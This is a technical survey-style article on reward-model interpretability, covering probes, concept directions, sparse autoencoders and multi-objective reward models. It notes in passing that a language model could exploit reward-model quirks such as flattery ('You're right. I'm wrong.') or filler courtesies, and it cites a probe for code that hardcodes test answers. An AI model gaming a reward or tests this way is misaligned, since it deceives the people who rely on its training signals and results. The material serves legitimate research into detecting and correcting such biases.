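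John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a check for this in 2019, called a control task. They gave each word a random label, the same one wherever the word appeared, and trained a second probe to predict these labels. Because the labels mean nothing, the second probe can succeed only by memorizing words. Its accuracy is a baseline for the original probe's accuracy. For a reward model, we could instead assign random labels to prompts, train a probe on some responses, and test it on other responses to the same prompts. High accuracy would show that the probe can recognize prompts, and that the original probe might be doing the same.

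Examples from the same preference pair also have to stay on the same side of the train-test split. The two responses share a prompt and often much of their wording, so training a probe on one gives it information about the other.

Even a probe that passes these checks shows only that the model represents the information. To find out whether the model uses it, we have to remove the information and see what changes. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) introduced this as a general method. It erased properties such as part of speech from the representations of BERT, an early language model, and measured the effect on its word predictions. It found that high probing accuracy did not mean that the model used the property.

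### How 95% became 65%

Kirin's study of human preference shows how much these controls can matter. It uses HH-RLHF data to test whether the activations of an ordinary language model, with no reward training, already reveal which of two responses a person preferred. The model, Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, is a looped transformer that passes each token through the same 48 layers four times.

In the first version of the paper, a small nonlinear network picked the preferred response 95.2% of the time and a linear probe 84.5%. In version 3, from November 2026, the figures are 64.7% for the network and 61.5% for the probe.

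The nonlinear network had learned to favor whichever response came first. Kirin had shuffled the order during training, but always put the preferred response first during testing. Accuracy was 94.9% when he reran that test, but fell to 19.2% when he put the preferred response second. In 75.8% of pairs, the network picked the first response in both orders. The corrected figure averages the two orders, which cancels the bias.

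The linear probe had a different problem, because some of its test pairs were also in its training data. Kirin had entered each pair twice, once as the difference Δ between the activations and once as −Δ with the opposite label, and had then split the rows at random, so many test rows were exact negatives of training rows. A probe with no constant term that gets Δ right also gets −Δ right, so part of the test measured memory of the training pairs. Sinha and colleagues also use mirrored rows, which is fine as long as a pair's two rows are both in the training set or both in the test set.

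The same mistake lowered the accuracy of a probe that labeled responses individually. It scored 21.75%, far below chance, because 74% of the test responses had a partner in the training data with nearly the same text and the opposite label. Kirin had originally taken this to mean that the model encodes preference only as a comparison between responses. With a proper split, the probe labels 54.9% of responses correctly and ranks pairs nearly as well as the difference probe (60.8% against 61.5%).

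A third error, in version 2, made the results look worse than they were. Long conversations were cut off before the point where the two responses differ, so 615 of the 8,000 test pairs became identical and were counted as incorrect.

The remaining 61.5% probably isn't an artifact of length, since the longer response is the right choice only 51.8% of the time. But the signal is weak, and Kirin has withdrawn the claim that his network outperformed trained reward models.

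### Six preference dimensions

*Probing Preference Representations* (Huo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applied probes to reward models on a larger scale. It tested for six properties: harmlessness, helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The examples came from human-labeled datasets, and a linear classifier predicted each label from the activation at the last token. The benchmark has an easy version with two labels per property, such as "harmful" and "harmless", and a hard version with three. The table gives accuracies on the easy version for four of the reward models.

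| Reward model | Harmless | Helpful | Correct | Coherent | Complex | Verbose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPM-LLaMA-3.1-8B | 90.9 | 71.1 | 72.6 | 69.9 | 91.1 | 82.2 |
| Eurus-RM-7B | 82.2 | 70.0 | 72.1 | 72.7 | 90.9 | 82.2 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 67.3 | 70.9 | 74.5 | 72.6 | 90.9 | 81.2 |
| RM-Gemma-2B | 54.5 | 71.7 | 74.5 | 72.5 | 90.9 | 82.2 |

No model ranked high on everything. On the hard version, GPM-LLaMA's average fell from 79.6% to 67.0%, and RM-Gemma's fell from 74.4% to 44.4%.

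The harmlessness column contains real differences, but I would put little weight on the complexity column, where five reward models with 2 to 8 billion parameters all score exactly 90.9%. A natural explanation is that about 91% of the test responses have the same label and the probes nearly always predict it. The score would then reflect the share of that label in the dataset rather than anything about the reward models.

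Huo and colleagues also tested whether probe accuracy predicts how useful a reward model is. They trained ten reward models, using two base models and five amounts of preference data, and then trained the same language model against each. For every property, probe accuracy correlated above 0.8 with the language model's win rate on that property. The benchmark is therefore a useful predictor, but the correlation doesn't show that the reward models used what the probes found, because more preference data would probably improve both probe accuracy and win rate.

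To find out which properties matter for a particular judgment, Huo and colleagues measured distances. For each property they computed centroids, which are roughly the average activations of responses with each label. They then took a new response's activation h and measured its distance to each centroid c:

d = ‖h − c‖

Huo and colleagues interpret a small distance to a property's centroids as a sign that the reward model relies on that property. For example, a prompt asking how to make a pipe bomb landed close to the harmlessness centroids. Some prompts and responses were far from the centroids of all six properties, and the researchers concluded that the scores in these cases may depend on something else, which they could not identify.

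This method can mislead because distance counts all directions equally, while the head's score depends on only one. In the two-dimensional example, changing a response's politeness moves it toward some centroids and away from others without affecting its score. The pipe bomb prompt may be close to the harmlessness centroids only because those examples are about similar topics. If a response is far from every centroid, its score might depend on an unnamed property, or the response might be about an unusual subject.

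Distance was still useful for filtering training samples. When Huo and colleagues discarded samples that were too far from every centroid, the resulting language model's win rate was 62.5%, compared with 57.3% for standard training and 54.3% when they discarded the same number at random. A reward model may well be less reliable on unfamiliar inputs, whatever its scores depend on.

### Concept directions in Skywork and ArmoRM

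Nadaf extracted six concept directions from Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B and from ArmoRM. ArmoRM is a reward model of the same size that rates a response on 19 objectives and combines the ratings using weights that depend on the prompt. He measured each direction's alignment (its cosine with the reward direction). He also added different multiples of each direction to the activation and recorded the slope (the change in score per unit added).

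| Concept | Skywork alignment | Skywork slope | Slope ÷ alignment | ArmoRM alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 0.340 | +1.002 | 2.95 | 0.074 |
| Verbosity | 0.323 | +0.911 | 2.82 | −0.052 |
| Helpfulness | 0.290 | +0.847 | 2.92 | 0.080 |
| Formality | 0.287 | +0.825 | 2.87 | 0.047 |
| Confidence | 0.261 | +0.766 | 2.93 | 0.062 |
| Hedging | 0.245 | +0.711 | 2.90 | 0.080 |

Nadaf describes the slopes as causal effects, and points to the straight lines on Skywork as a strong sign that the model represents these concepts linearly. But the fourth column is nearly constant, which is what we should expect if he added the directions right before the reward head. There, the algebra is

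r(h + αv) − r(h) = α (w · v) = α ‖w‖ cos(v, w).

The slope is then the alignment times the length of w, and the line is straight for any direction, even a random one. Nadaf's library uses the final layer by default to extract a direction and to add it. If he kept that setting, the slopes are the alignments in different units, and the small variation in the ratio could come from the normalization step before the head. Adding the directions at a middle layer would be a real experiment, because the remaining layers could amplify them, cancel them or leave them with no effect. It would be worth doing, since Nadaf found that direct contributions don't predict the effects of patching.

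At the final layer, even the alignments contain less than they seem to. Because v comes from the average difference between two groups of texts, we can write

cos(v, w) = (average score of positive texts − average score of negative texts) / (‖w‖ ‖m₊ − m₋‖)

again ignoring normalization. A positive alignment for verbosity therefore means that the verbose examples scored higher than the others, which we could have learned by scoring them. It can't tell us whether verbosity was the reason.

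There is some evidence that it wasn't. Confidence and hedging are near opposites, so if their directions captured only those concepts, we would expect one alignment to be positive and the other negative. But all six alignments are positive. Perhaps the positive examples for all six concepts were better or fuller responses, like the polite responses in the two-dimensional example.

Nadaf's tests with paired texts support the same conclusion. The two texts in each pair have the same content, but one is, for example, longer or more flattering. Skywork gave lower scores to the longer, more confident and more sycophantic versions, even though verbosity, confidence and agreement had positive alignments. ArmoRM also penalized sycophancy, but rewarded confidence. Nadaf suggests that Skywork rewards agreement when it is substantive and penalizes it when it is flattery. This is possible, but the tests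 used only three pairs for length and two for each other attribute. His large effect size for sycophancy on Skywork, −5.82, could come from two small drops of nearly equal size, because it is the average change divided by the spread of the changes.

Fein and colleagues ran similar tests on thousands of questions, with a later Skywork model also built on Llama-3.1-8B. It penalized length too: a correct math answer beat an incorrect one 75.2% of the time when concise, but 67.7% when verbose. Contrary to Nadaf's result, when given a wrong answer with and without an expression of uncertainty, the model preferred the confident version at least 90% of the time on all four datasets. It was also somewhat sycophantic, siding with a user's wrong suggestion on 31% of the questions it could otherwise answer correctly. The models and texts differ, so this doesn't refute Nadaf's results, but two pairs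 are clearly too few to characterize a reward model.

### Penalizing and removing directions

Researchers have also used probes to change reward models. In 2024, Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, trained a probe to distinguish sycophantic from non-sycophantic responses using a reward model's activations. They then subtracted the probe's output S from the reward R:

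R′ = R − λS

They chose λ so that the penalty varied about three-quarters as much as the reward across responses to the same prompt.

To test the penalty, they had a language model comment on 300 poems, sometimes telling it that the user liked or disliked the poem. They generated up to 32 comments per prompt and kept the highest-scoring one. Choosing from more comments made the feedback depend more on the user's opinion when they used the original reward from UltraRM, a 13-billion-parameter reward model, and less when they included the penalty.

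This shows that the activations contain usable information about sycophancy, but not that the original score depended on that information. A penalty works whether or not it did. In the two-dimensional example, subtracting the politeness probe's output from the score would penalize politeness, even though the original score did not depend on it.

Later work has removed directions instead of penalizing them. Fein and colleagues take the final activation and subtract its component along a concept direction v. With a linear head, this gives

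r = w · (h − (v · h)v) + b = (w − (w · v)v) · h + b

so removing the direction from every activation is the same as editing the reward direction once. If v is perpendicular to w, nothing changes, which makes removal a test of use as well as a repair.

They tried this on length, using concise and verbose versions of correct math answers. The table shows how often each version scored higher than an incorrect answer, before and after removal.

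| Reward model | Concise, before | Concise, after | Verbose, before | Verbose, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5 | 45.8 | 83.7 | 46.6 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2 | 81.9 | 56.2 | 75.5 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9 | 84.5 | 71.0 | 81.4 |

DeBERTa, an older model, barely distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones and had been rewarding length. The two newer models had been penalizing length, and removing the length direction eliminated most of that penalty with almost no loss of accuracy on concise answers. Removal worked even better for uncertainty. Hedging a correct answer had lowered accuracy by an average of 22.6 points across five reward models, and after removal the effect ranged from −3.6 to +1.8 points. Removing the length direction lowered average accuracy on RewardBench2, a general test of reward models, from 70.1% to 69.3%.

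*BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) makes the same kind of edit to the reward head but adjusts its strength for each property. It chooses the edits for a new dataset without using human preference labels, by measuring how strongly the scores vary with each property and how much each edit would change the scores. Combining several edits raised accuracy by an average of 8.3, 18.0 and 6.9 points on three benchmarks designed to expose such biases. The paper also reports that language models trained on the edited scores were less verbose and less sycophantic.

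Removing a direction that mixes two properties can create a bias the model didn't have. If we remove the contaminated politeness direction (0.45, 0.89) from the two-dimensional model, the reward direction changes from (1, 0) to (0.8, −0.4). A correct and polite response now scores 1.2 and a correct and blunt one 2.0, so politeness lowers the score, whereas it had no effect before the removal.

Something similar may explain why Fein and colleagues had little success with sycophancy. They built a direction from responses that agreed or disagreed with an answer the user had suggested. On MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, removing this direction from AllenAI-Llama-8B reduced agreement with wrong suggestions from 50.0% to 36.2%. But on questions the model would otherwise have got wrong, it also reduced agreement with correct suggestions from 82.6% to 37.2%. To remove only harmful agreement,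 we would need a direction that separates it from helpful agreement. Fein and colleagues trained linear classifiers to find one in each of the five reward models. The classifiers' AUC ranged from 0.49 to 0.77, compared with up to 1.00 for length. AUC is the probability of ranking a random example of one kind above a random example of the other, so 0.5 is chance.

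## Sparse features found in a trained reward model

Probes and concept directions find only the properties researchers chose to look for, and a direction built from examples can mix several properties. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns a dictionary of many thousands of directions without needing a list of properties, and represents each activation as a sum of a few of them. Researchers then read the texts that activate each direction and try to work out what it stands for.

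### From an activation to a few features

A language model seems to represent far more properties than an activation has entries, so it can't give each property its own entry. The method rests on the hypothesis that the model instead represents each property as a direction, and that these directions can overlap slightly because only a few properties are present at any one token. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) concludes that this hypothesis holds in some settings and fails in others.

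An SAE takes one activation h at a time. Its encoder computes a number for every feature i in the dictionary:

a_i = u_i · h + c_i

where u_i is a list of weights and c_i is a constant. A linear probe does the same calculation, but here nobody supplies labels. A sparsity rule then sets most of these numbers to zero. The simplest rule, TopK, keeps the k largest, with k often between 32 and 150. The numbers that survive are the features' strengths, f_i.

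The decoder gives each feature a direction d_i of length 1 and adds the directions up in proportion to their strengths:

ĥ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + d₀

where d₀ is a constant vector. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to minimize the average reconstruction loss, ‖h − ĥ‖², over millions of activations. The reward model itself does not change.

Older SAEs set only the negative numbers to zero and add a penalty of λ times the sum of the strengths to the loss. The penalty pushes unneeded strengths to zero, but it also makes the remaining ones too small, a problem known as shrinkage. Suppose one feature is active and the best reconstruction would give it a strength of 3. The SAE minimizes (3 − f)² + λf, where f is the feature's strength, and the minimum is at f = 3 − λ/2. With λ = 0.4 the strength is 2.8, so any share of the score we calculate from it will be about 7% too small. Gated SAEs avoid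 this by using one calculation to decide whether a feature is active and another to set its strength.

Training gives each feature an index number but no name. To name a feature, a researcher runs a large collection of texts through the model, picks out the passages where the feature is strongest, and looks for what they have in common. Researchers now use language models for much of this last step.

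### A feature's share of the score

The reward head is linear, so the score divides among the features in the same way as the final activation. If e = h − ĥ is the reconstruction error, then

r = f₁(w · d₁) + f₂(w · d₂) + … + w · e + (w · d₀ + b).

Each feature contributes its strength times the dot product of its direction with the reward direction. The bracket at the end is the same for every text, so it cancels when we compare two responses:

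r(chosen) − r(rejected) = Σ [f_i(chosen) − f_i(rejected)] (w · d_i) + w · [e(chosen) − e(rejected)].

Nadaf includes the decomposition in his library and points out that w · d_i does not depend on the text, so we can rank all the features in a dictionary by it without scoring any responses. His list of next experiments includes testing whether a small number of features account for most of the variation in scores.

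For an example, take a final activation with two entries, a reward direction w = (0.5, −1), and no constants.

| Part of the activation | Direction | Strength | w · direction | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | (1, 0) | 3 | 0.5 | +1.5 |
| Feature 2 | (0.6, 0.8) | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Reconstruction error | | | | −0.2 |
| Score | | | | 0.8 |

The two features add up to (3.6, 0.8), which would score 1.0. The true activation is (3.6, 1.0), and its score is 0.5 × 3.6 − 1.0 = 0.8. The features therefore leave −0.2 of the score unexplained.

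This SAE is very good by the standard used in training, since the error is only about 5% as long as the activation. But the error's effect on the score is a quarter as large as the score. Training would have penalized an error of the same length along (2, 1) equally, even though that error would not have changed the score.

The error can also contain a meaningful feature. Suppose the dictionary has a third feature with direction (0, 1), and the encoder assigns it a value of 0.2. TopK with k = 2 discards it because its value is the smallest of the three. With k = 3, the reconstruction would have been perfect and the third feature would have contributed −0.2 to the score. If that feature represented a factual mistake, the explanation with k = 2 would omit a real reason for the score because the feature made up only a small part of the activation.

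Ablation requires similar care. Subtracting feature 2 from the true activation leaves (3.0, 0.2), which scores 1.3, so the score rises by 0.5 as the formula predicts. Replacing the activation with a reconstruction that omits feature 2 gives (3, 0), which scores 1.5. The score now rises by 0.7, of which 0.2 comes from discarding the reconstruction error. The discrepancy can be much larger in practice. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) describes a test on a probe that detects cheating in computer code, such as hardcoding the answers to visible tests. Ablating 50 features flipped 32.7% of the probe's predictions on reconstructions but only 2.1% on the original activations, so most of what the probe relied on was evidently not in those features.

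The contribution formula is exact only for the final activation, just before the head. At an earlier layer, it omits the effects a feature has through later layers. For instance, a feature for web addresses may be active only in the middle of a response, so it can affect the score only through later layers. To measure that effect, we have to change the feature and run the rest of the network.

### Estimating thousands of ablations at once

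The direct experiment sets one feature's strength to zero at every token and records the new score. With 32,000 features in a layer, that means up to 32,000 runs for each batch of texts. Attribution patching estimates all the results from one forward and one backward pass. The backward pass gives the gradient ∂r/∂f, the rate at which the score changes with a feature's strength at each token. If that rate stayed constant all the way down to zero, removing feature i would change the score by

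Δr ≈ −Σ_t f_(i,t) · ∂r/∂f_(i,t)

where t runs over the tokens. Just before the head, the gradient is w · d_i and the estimate is exact.

We can also compare a feature's strength on one text with its strength on another, instead of with zero. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) does this with language models. To take the gradients, it adds the SAE's reconstruction to the activation and subtracts an identical copy, which the gradient calculation treats as a constant. The two cancel, so the model's output stays the same, but the gradients pass through the features.

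The estimate fails when the score responds to a feature in steps or levels off. Suppose a feature lowers the score by its strength, up to a maximum of 1, and its strength is 3. A small change in strength then doesn't affect the score, so the gradient is zero and attribution patching predicts no effect, although ablation would raise the score by 1. Integrated Gradients gives a closer estimate here because it averages gradients taken at several strengths. At four evenly spaced strengths (0.375, 1.125, 1.875 and 2.625), the gradients are −1, 0, 0 and 0. Their average is −0.25, which predicts a rise of 0.75. This is still an estimate, so attribution patching is best used to shortlist features for real ablations.

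### Riggs and Brinkmann's preference model

*Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders* (Riggs and Brinkmann, 2024) gives an early, detailed account of this procedure on a reward model, which it calls a preference model. The model has 7 billion parameters, is based on GPT-J, an older language model, and was trained on the HH-RLHF preference data. Brinkmann trained Gated SAEs on its residual stream at layers 2, 8, 12, 14, 16 and 20, each with about 32,000 features.

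To find the features that mattered, they scored the preference pairs, dropped the very long ones, and kept the 2,000 pairs with the largest difference in score. They used attribution patching with four gradient steps to narrow the 32,000 features in a layer to 300, then ablated those one at a time, which took about a hundredth of the computation needed to ablate them all. Riggs then read the texts where a feature had the largest effect, guessed what it detected, and wrote new responses to test the guess.

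| Text in the response | Effect on the score | What ablation did |
|---|---|---|
| "I don't know" | Lower | One feature: recovered part of the loss |
| Repeated text | Lower | Two features: closed the gap for some responses, but not on average |
| Web addresses | Lower | Five features: left a gap |
| "Thank you. No problem!" | Higher | Four features: removed the whole gain in only two test responses |
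| "You're right. I'm wrong." | Higher | Three features: removed part of the gain |

In one pair, removing feature 11612, the feature for "I don't know", raised the chosen response's score from 4.79 to 6.02. The rejected response's score stayed the same because the feature was not active there. In a test that Riggs wrote, "I don't know" scored −7.19, lower than "Paris is the capital of France" and even a "yo mama" joke. Removing the feature raised the score of every response on which it was active, but not by enough to explain the whole difference. Punctuation was one confounding factor, since responses with it scored higher.

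Ablating the main feature for repeated text also left a gap in scores, so Riggs searched for other features that might respond to the same thing and found one active on punctuation after repeated text. The two directions had a cosine of 0.14, several times what we would expect from random directions. Removing both features brought three of the four test responses to about the same score. Averaged over five questions and four paraphrases, ablation had its largest effect on exact repeats, a small effect on paraphrases and none on unrelated responses, as we would expect if the features detect repetition.

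The web address features were active on separate pieces of an address, such as "://" and the slash after ".com". An invented address scored lower than an irrelevant fact about Paris, and ablating the five most important features did not fix this. The penalty probably comes from the training data, where addresses appear more often in rejected responses than in chosen ones.

The other two patterns show how easily a language model could exploit this reward model. Putting "Thank you. No problem!" around the correct answer "France's capital is Paris" raised its score without adding information. Telling the user "You're right. I'm wrong." also raised the score, both for this question and for questions about the author of *Huckleberry Finn*, the largest mammal and the number of planets.

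Several features that failed the test were active on film titles and famous names. Ablating them affected the score, but Riggs couldn't use them to write responses whose scores changed as expected. He suspects they belong to a group of features for items in a list.

Ablation removed only part of the effect, possibly because other features or the reconstruction error carry the rest. Later layers could also recover some of the missing information from elsewhere in the text, or the rewritten responses could differ in unintended ways, as the ones with different punctuation did. The experiments don't separate these possibilities. The explanations were only partly faithful, since they usually predicted the direction of the change but not its size.

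Riggs and Brinkmann also report that the SAEs for later layers were harder to interpret and reconstructed the activations less well. Their test prompts were all under 100 tokens, and none included several rounds of conversation. They kept only the 2,000 pairs with the largest score differences, out of about 155,000, so they will have missed features that matter for closer decisions, where an explanation would often be most useful.

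A commenter on the post asked whether Riggs could have found the same patterns without an SAE, by reading and editing high-scoring responses. Riggs replied that features help isolate an effect. For example, someone who shortens a response to test for length bias might also delete its final punctuation, and the features would reveal the second change. This is a good argument for using SAEs alongside edits. But the study does not compare the two approaches, and a careful reader could probably have spotted some of these patterns in the scored responses.

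Another reader suggested that the model might judge ordinary responses more sensibly than these artificial ones. Riggs thought this was likely for the "thank you" example. He also considered the reward model weak, because chosen responses in its training data scored only 1.36 higher than rejected ones on average. A gap of that size corresponds to an 80% predicted probability that the chosen response is preferred. A better reward model might therefore not have the same features.

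### Learned feedback patterns in tuned language models

A year earlier, in *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models*, Marks, Abdullah and colleagues (2023) used SAEs to study what language models had learned from feedback during preference training. These models write text rather than scoring it. They have no reward direction, so we can't calculate a feature's contribution as f_i(w · d_i).

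In their main experiment, Marks and colleagues used a reward they knew exactly. It came from VADER, a list of words that people had rated from −4 for very negative to +4 for very positive. The reward for a text was the sum of its words' ratings divided by 5, limited to between −10 and 10. The researchers trained three small language models, with 70 to 160 million parameters, to continue film reviews under this reward, then selected the five MLPs that had changed most during training.

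For each MLP they trained two SAEs of different sizes and looked for features that appeared in both, because these are more likely to come from the language model than from the SAE. GPT-4 described these features and judged which were relevant to the training task. If its judgments were right, ablating the relevant features should have lowered the models' reward. The average reward fell from 2.07 to 1.96 in one model and from 1.95 to 1.69 in another, but stayed at 1.43 in the third. The selected features evidently account for only a small part of what the models learned.

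Marks and colleagues also trained probes on the SAE outputs to predict each word's rating. The probes got the sign right for 76% to 82% of positive words and 84% to 92% of negative ones. They were much worse at ranking the words, with rank correlations between 0.02 and 0.09. For example, one probe predicted −0.81 for "precious", which has a VADER rating of 2.7.

On two further tasks that used ordinary preference training, the probes reached at least 99.8% accuracy. However, they only had to distinguish texts that a language model had rewritten to be clearly good or clearly bad by the task's standard. A probe could probably do this in a model without preference training. The texts in real preference pairs are much harder to tell apart, as Kirin's corrected results showed.

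The comparison with a known reward is the main advantage of this design. Riggs and Brinkmann had no independent list of what their reward model rewarded, so they couldn't tell how many important features they had missed.

### Misleading names

A feature's name is a hypothesis about what the feature detects, and the example texts used to choose the name can bias it. In an earlier post about this work, Marks and colleagues asked GPT-4 to describe 50 features of a model trained to write positive film reviews. GPT-4 described 21 of them as detecting opinions or reviews about films. It gave the same description to 13 of 50 features in the original model, which had not had this training. Marks and colleagues thought it very unlikely that the original model had so many features specific to films. All the example texts were film reviews, so a feature for negative opinions in general would have looked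 like a feature for negative film reviews.

The same post describes a way to grade feature descriptions. GPT-4 reads a description and predicts how strongly the feature will activate on each token, and the grade is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. *SAEExplainer* (2026) uses actual activations as a reward for training a language model to write the descriptions. The first round of this training improved one measure of the descriptions' accuracy by 26% over a model that had only learned to imitate existing descriptions.

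Feature names in current databases can still be badly wrong. In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) looked for features that respond to formatting in reward models built on Llama-3.1-8B. One feature they found responds to the asterisks and underscores that mark emphasis, but its existing name is "references to data structures and functions used in programming". The passages where it is strongest show this response even in a sentence that has nothing to do with programming. Another feature responds to headings and code blocks but is named for software installation instructions. If these features raised the score, anyone who relied on the names would conclude that the reward model favors technical content, when it favors bold type and headings.

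Sun and colleagues avoided this mistake by starting from pairs of texts instead of names. They had a language model write 500 formatted responses and unformatted copies with the same words, then selected the features whose strength differed most consistently between the two versions.

A feature's name can also fit its strongest activations but not the rest. Suppose a feature has a strength of 10 on "You're absolutely right" and 2 on any other sentence that begins with "You're". The 20 strongest examples would all express agreement, so we would call it an agreement feature. If w · d_i = 0.1, the feature adds 1.0 to the score of each response with the first phrase and 0.2 to each response with one of the other sentences. In a dataset with 5 of the former and 400 of the latter, it adds a total of 5 points to responses that fit its name and 80 points to responses that don't. To catch this, we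 should read examples from the whole range of strengths and weight them by their effect on the score.

### Split, absorbed and unstable features

The number of features for a concept depends partly on dictionary size. In a larger SAE, one broad feature often splits into several narrow ones. Barez and colleagues give the example of a feature for "bank" that splits into features for investment banks and river banks. That split is useful, but other splits produce features that respond only to particular words or symbols. The features for pieces of web addresses in Riggs and Brinkmann's study seem to be an example.

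Splitting affects any ranking of features by importance. Suppose web addresses lower a score by 3. In a small dictionary, this might appear as one feature at −3, near the top of the list. In a larger one, it might appear as six features at −0.5 each, below many less important concepts. Ablating only one of the six would suggest that web addresses hardly matter. It therefore makes sense to group features that have similar directions, or that tend to be active together, before ranking or ablating them.

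A related problem is absorption, in which a specific feature takes over part of a general one. Barez and colleagues describe a feature for words that start with "s" that isn't active on "short", because a separate feature for "short" covers that case. In a reward model, a feature for apologies might be inactive on the most common apology. Someone who checked only that feature would wrongly conclude that a response containing that apology doesn't apologize.

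Dictionaries also vary between training runs. According to Barez and colleagues, retraining the same SAE on the same data from a different random starting point often reproduces fewer than half of the features. Frequent features with clear meanings tend to reappear. A claim like "feature 11612 lowers the score" therefore depends on the particular SAE as well as the reward model, whereas anyone can check whether "I don't know" lowers the score by scoring responses, without an SAE.

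### Do the limits persist in newer reward models?

Researchers have since applied SAEs to much better reward models. *Causal Reward Adjustment* (2025) trains an SAE on each layer of a reward model that scores reasoning steps, *SAFER* (2025) looks for features related to safety, and *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) looks for features that make preferences flip when the wording changes. Sun and colleagues tested six reward models and measured how well the SAEs worked at each layer, so their work provides the most useful evidence on the limits Riggs and Brinkmann reported.

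They used existing SAEs from Llama Scope, a public collection trained on the original Llama-3.1-8B language model, with 131,072 features per layer. To check whether these SAEs suit a reward model, they replaced Skywork's activations with the reconstructions, without removing any features, and measured the change in the score. In layers 0 to 9, the average change was between 0.65 and 1.14. Using a later version of the same model, Nadaf found average score gaps of 4.5 to 9.4 between the two responses in a pair. Part of the change may be the same for both responses and cancel, but an error of this size could easily reverse a close decision.

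Beyond layer 9, the reconstruction error grew by orders of magnitude and the change in the score became erratic. Sun and colleagues think this happened because reward training changed the later layers so much that SAEs from the original model no longer fit. But they also report nearly the same reconstruction error on the original model, so reward training is probably not the whole explanation. Riggs and Brinkmann trained their SAEs on the reward model itself and still got poor results in later layers. They suggest that late activations may not be sums of a few features.

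This is a serious limitation, because the contribution formula is exact only at the end of the network, where SAEs have worked worst. Much of the judgment also seems to form in the later layers. Nadaf applied the reward direction to the residual stream after each layer of Skywork and found that the gap between two responses' scores reached half its final size only about 90% of the way through the network. The first ten of 32 layers, which come long before that point, are a good place to find features for asterisks and web addresses, but perhaps not for whether an argument is sound. Reward models may therefore seem shallower than they are, partly because SAEs have worked better in earlier layers.

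The gap also remained when Sun and colleagues removed the ten features most closely tied to formatting and tested the reward models on the RM-Bench benchmark, which pairs correct and incorrect responses in different styles. The correct response has the better formatting in the easy version, and the incorrect response has it in the hard version. A model that ignored formatting should do about equally well on both.

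| Average accuracy of six reward models | Easy | Hard | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before removing the features | 88.1 | 46.2 | 41.9 |
| After removing the features | 83.0 | 53.5 | 29.5 |

Removing the ten features eliminated about 30% of the difference. Accuracy fell by only 1.0 point on average when both responses had the same formatting, so the intervention did little damage. The easy and hard scores also moved closer together as Sun and colleagues removed more features, up to 50, which fits the idea that many features contribute to the effect. As in the two-entry example, however, their method replaces the activation with an edited reconstruction, so some of the change could come from discarding the reconstruction error. Comparing the result with an unedited reconstruction would show whether it does.

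They conclude that this kind of repair requires an SAE, because accuracy fell to between 47.6% and 59.5%, close to chance, when they instead subtracted the average difference between formatted and plain activations. But this simpler method subtracted the same vector from every response, including those with no formatting to remove. Fein and colleagues had removed only the component along a concept direction and lost less than a point of accuracy on a general test. SAEs may still be better, but this comparison doesn't show that they are necessary.

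The selected features were fairly stable given enough data. Nine of the ten features selected with 500 pairs were also selected with 1,000, but only three were selected with 50. Features selected on one reward model also responded to formatting in the others, which is unsurprising since all six come from the same language model. Their effect on the score was less consistent, so it has to be measured separately in each reward model. Removing Skywork's ten features from the Tulu reward model lowered its average accuracy from 66.5% to 60.0%, while removing the ten selected for Tulu raised it to 68.1%.

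Riggs and Brinkmann found that most of the features in their dictionaries made no difference to the score, and proposed training SAEs to preserve score differences as well as activations. The features would then have to include more of what the score depends on. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) goes further by making the features part of the reward model, so the score comes directly from them.

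## Reward models built on sparse features

An SAE attached to a finished reward model always leaves part of the score in its reconstruction error. SARM, the reward model described in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, avoids this by computing the score from the features alone:

r = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + f_M w_M

Here f_i is the strength of feature i, and w_i is a weight learned from preference pairs. The model has no decoder, so anything in the activation that the encoder doesn't capture can't affect the score. The list of contributions is complete and adds up exactly to the score.

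An ordinary reward head also computes its score as an exact sum, w · h, with one term for each of the 4,096 entries of the final activation. This sum doesn't explain the score because nobody knows what the individual entries represent. SARM's sum is a better explanation only if it has few terms and we can say what each one means.

### ArmoRM's named qualities

Another way to get meaningful terms is to choose them in advance. Wang, Xiong and colleagues did this in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (2024) to build ArmoRM, the model Nadaf compared with Skywork. They froze an existing Llama-3 8B reward model and fitted 19 linear outputs to ratings from eight datasets. Each output predicts the rating for one quality, such as helpfulness, honesty or code readability.

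A small second network, the gate, reads the prompt and gives each quality a weight. The weights are never negative and sum to one, so safety can count heavily for a question about weapons and hardly at all for algebra. Most of the predicted ratings also rose with length. To correct for this, Wang, Xiong and colleagues subtract a multiple of the verbosity rating from each one:

r_i′ = r_i − λ_i · r_verbosity

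They choose λ_i so that the adjusted rating no longer correlates with verbosity on a reference dataset. The score for a response to prompt x is then

R = g₁(x) r₁′ + g₂(x) r₂′ + … + g₁₉(x) r₁₉′

where g_i(x) is the gate's weight for quality i. Two responses to the same prompt share these weights, so the gap between them divides cleanly. Suppose the gate gives 0.7 to helpfulness and 0.3 to correctness, and the adjusted ratings are 0.8 and 0.5 for one response and 0.6 and 0.7 for the other. The first response wins by 0.7 × 0.2 − 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.08, because its lead in helpfulness outweighs its deficit in correctness. This tells us more than a bare score does, and it didn't cost accuracy. ArmoRM scored 89.0 on the RewardBench test, compared with 83.6 for the reward model it was built on.

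But the model doesn't explain its ratings on the 19 qualities. A helpfulness rating of 0.8 is a sum over 4,096 unnamed entries, so we can't tell whether it came from a correct answer or a friendly tone. What "helpfulness" means also depends on who rated the responses. ArmoRM has two helpfulness outputs, one fitted to ratings by human annotators and one to ratings by GPT-4, and Wang, Xiong and colleagues kept them separate because the two sets of judges followed different rubrics. Collecting such ratings is also expensive. *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks* (2025) describes a similar model that reduces the cost by requesting only the labels expected to be most informative.

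### How SARM works

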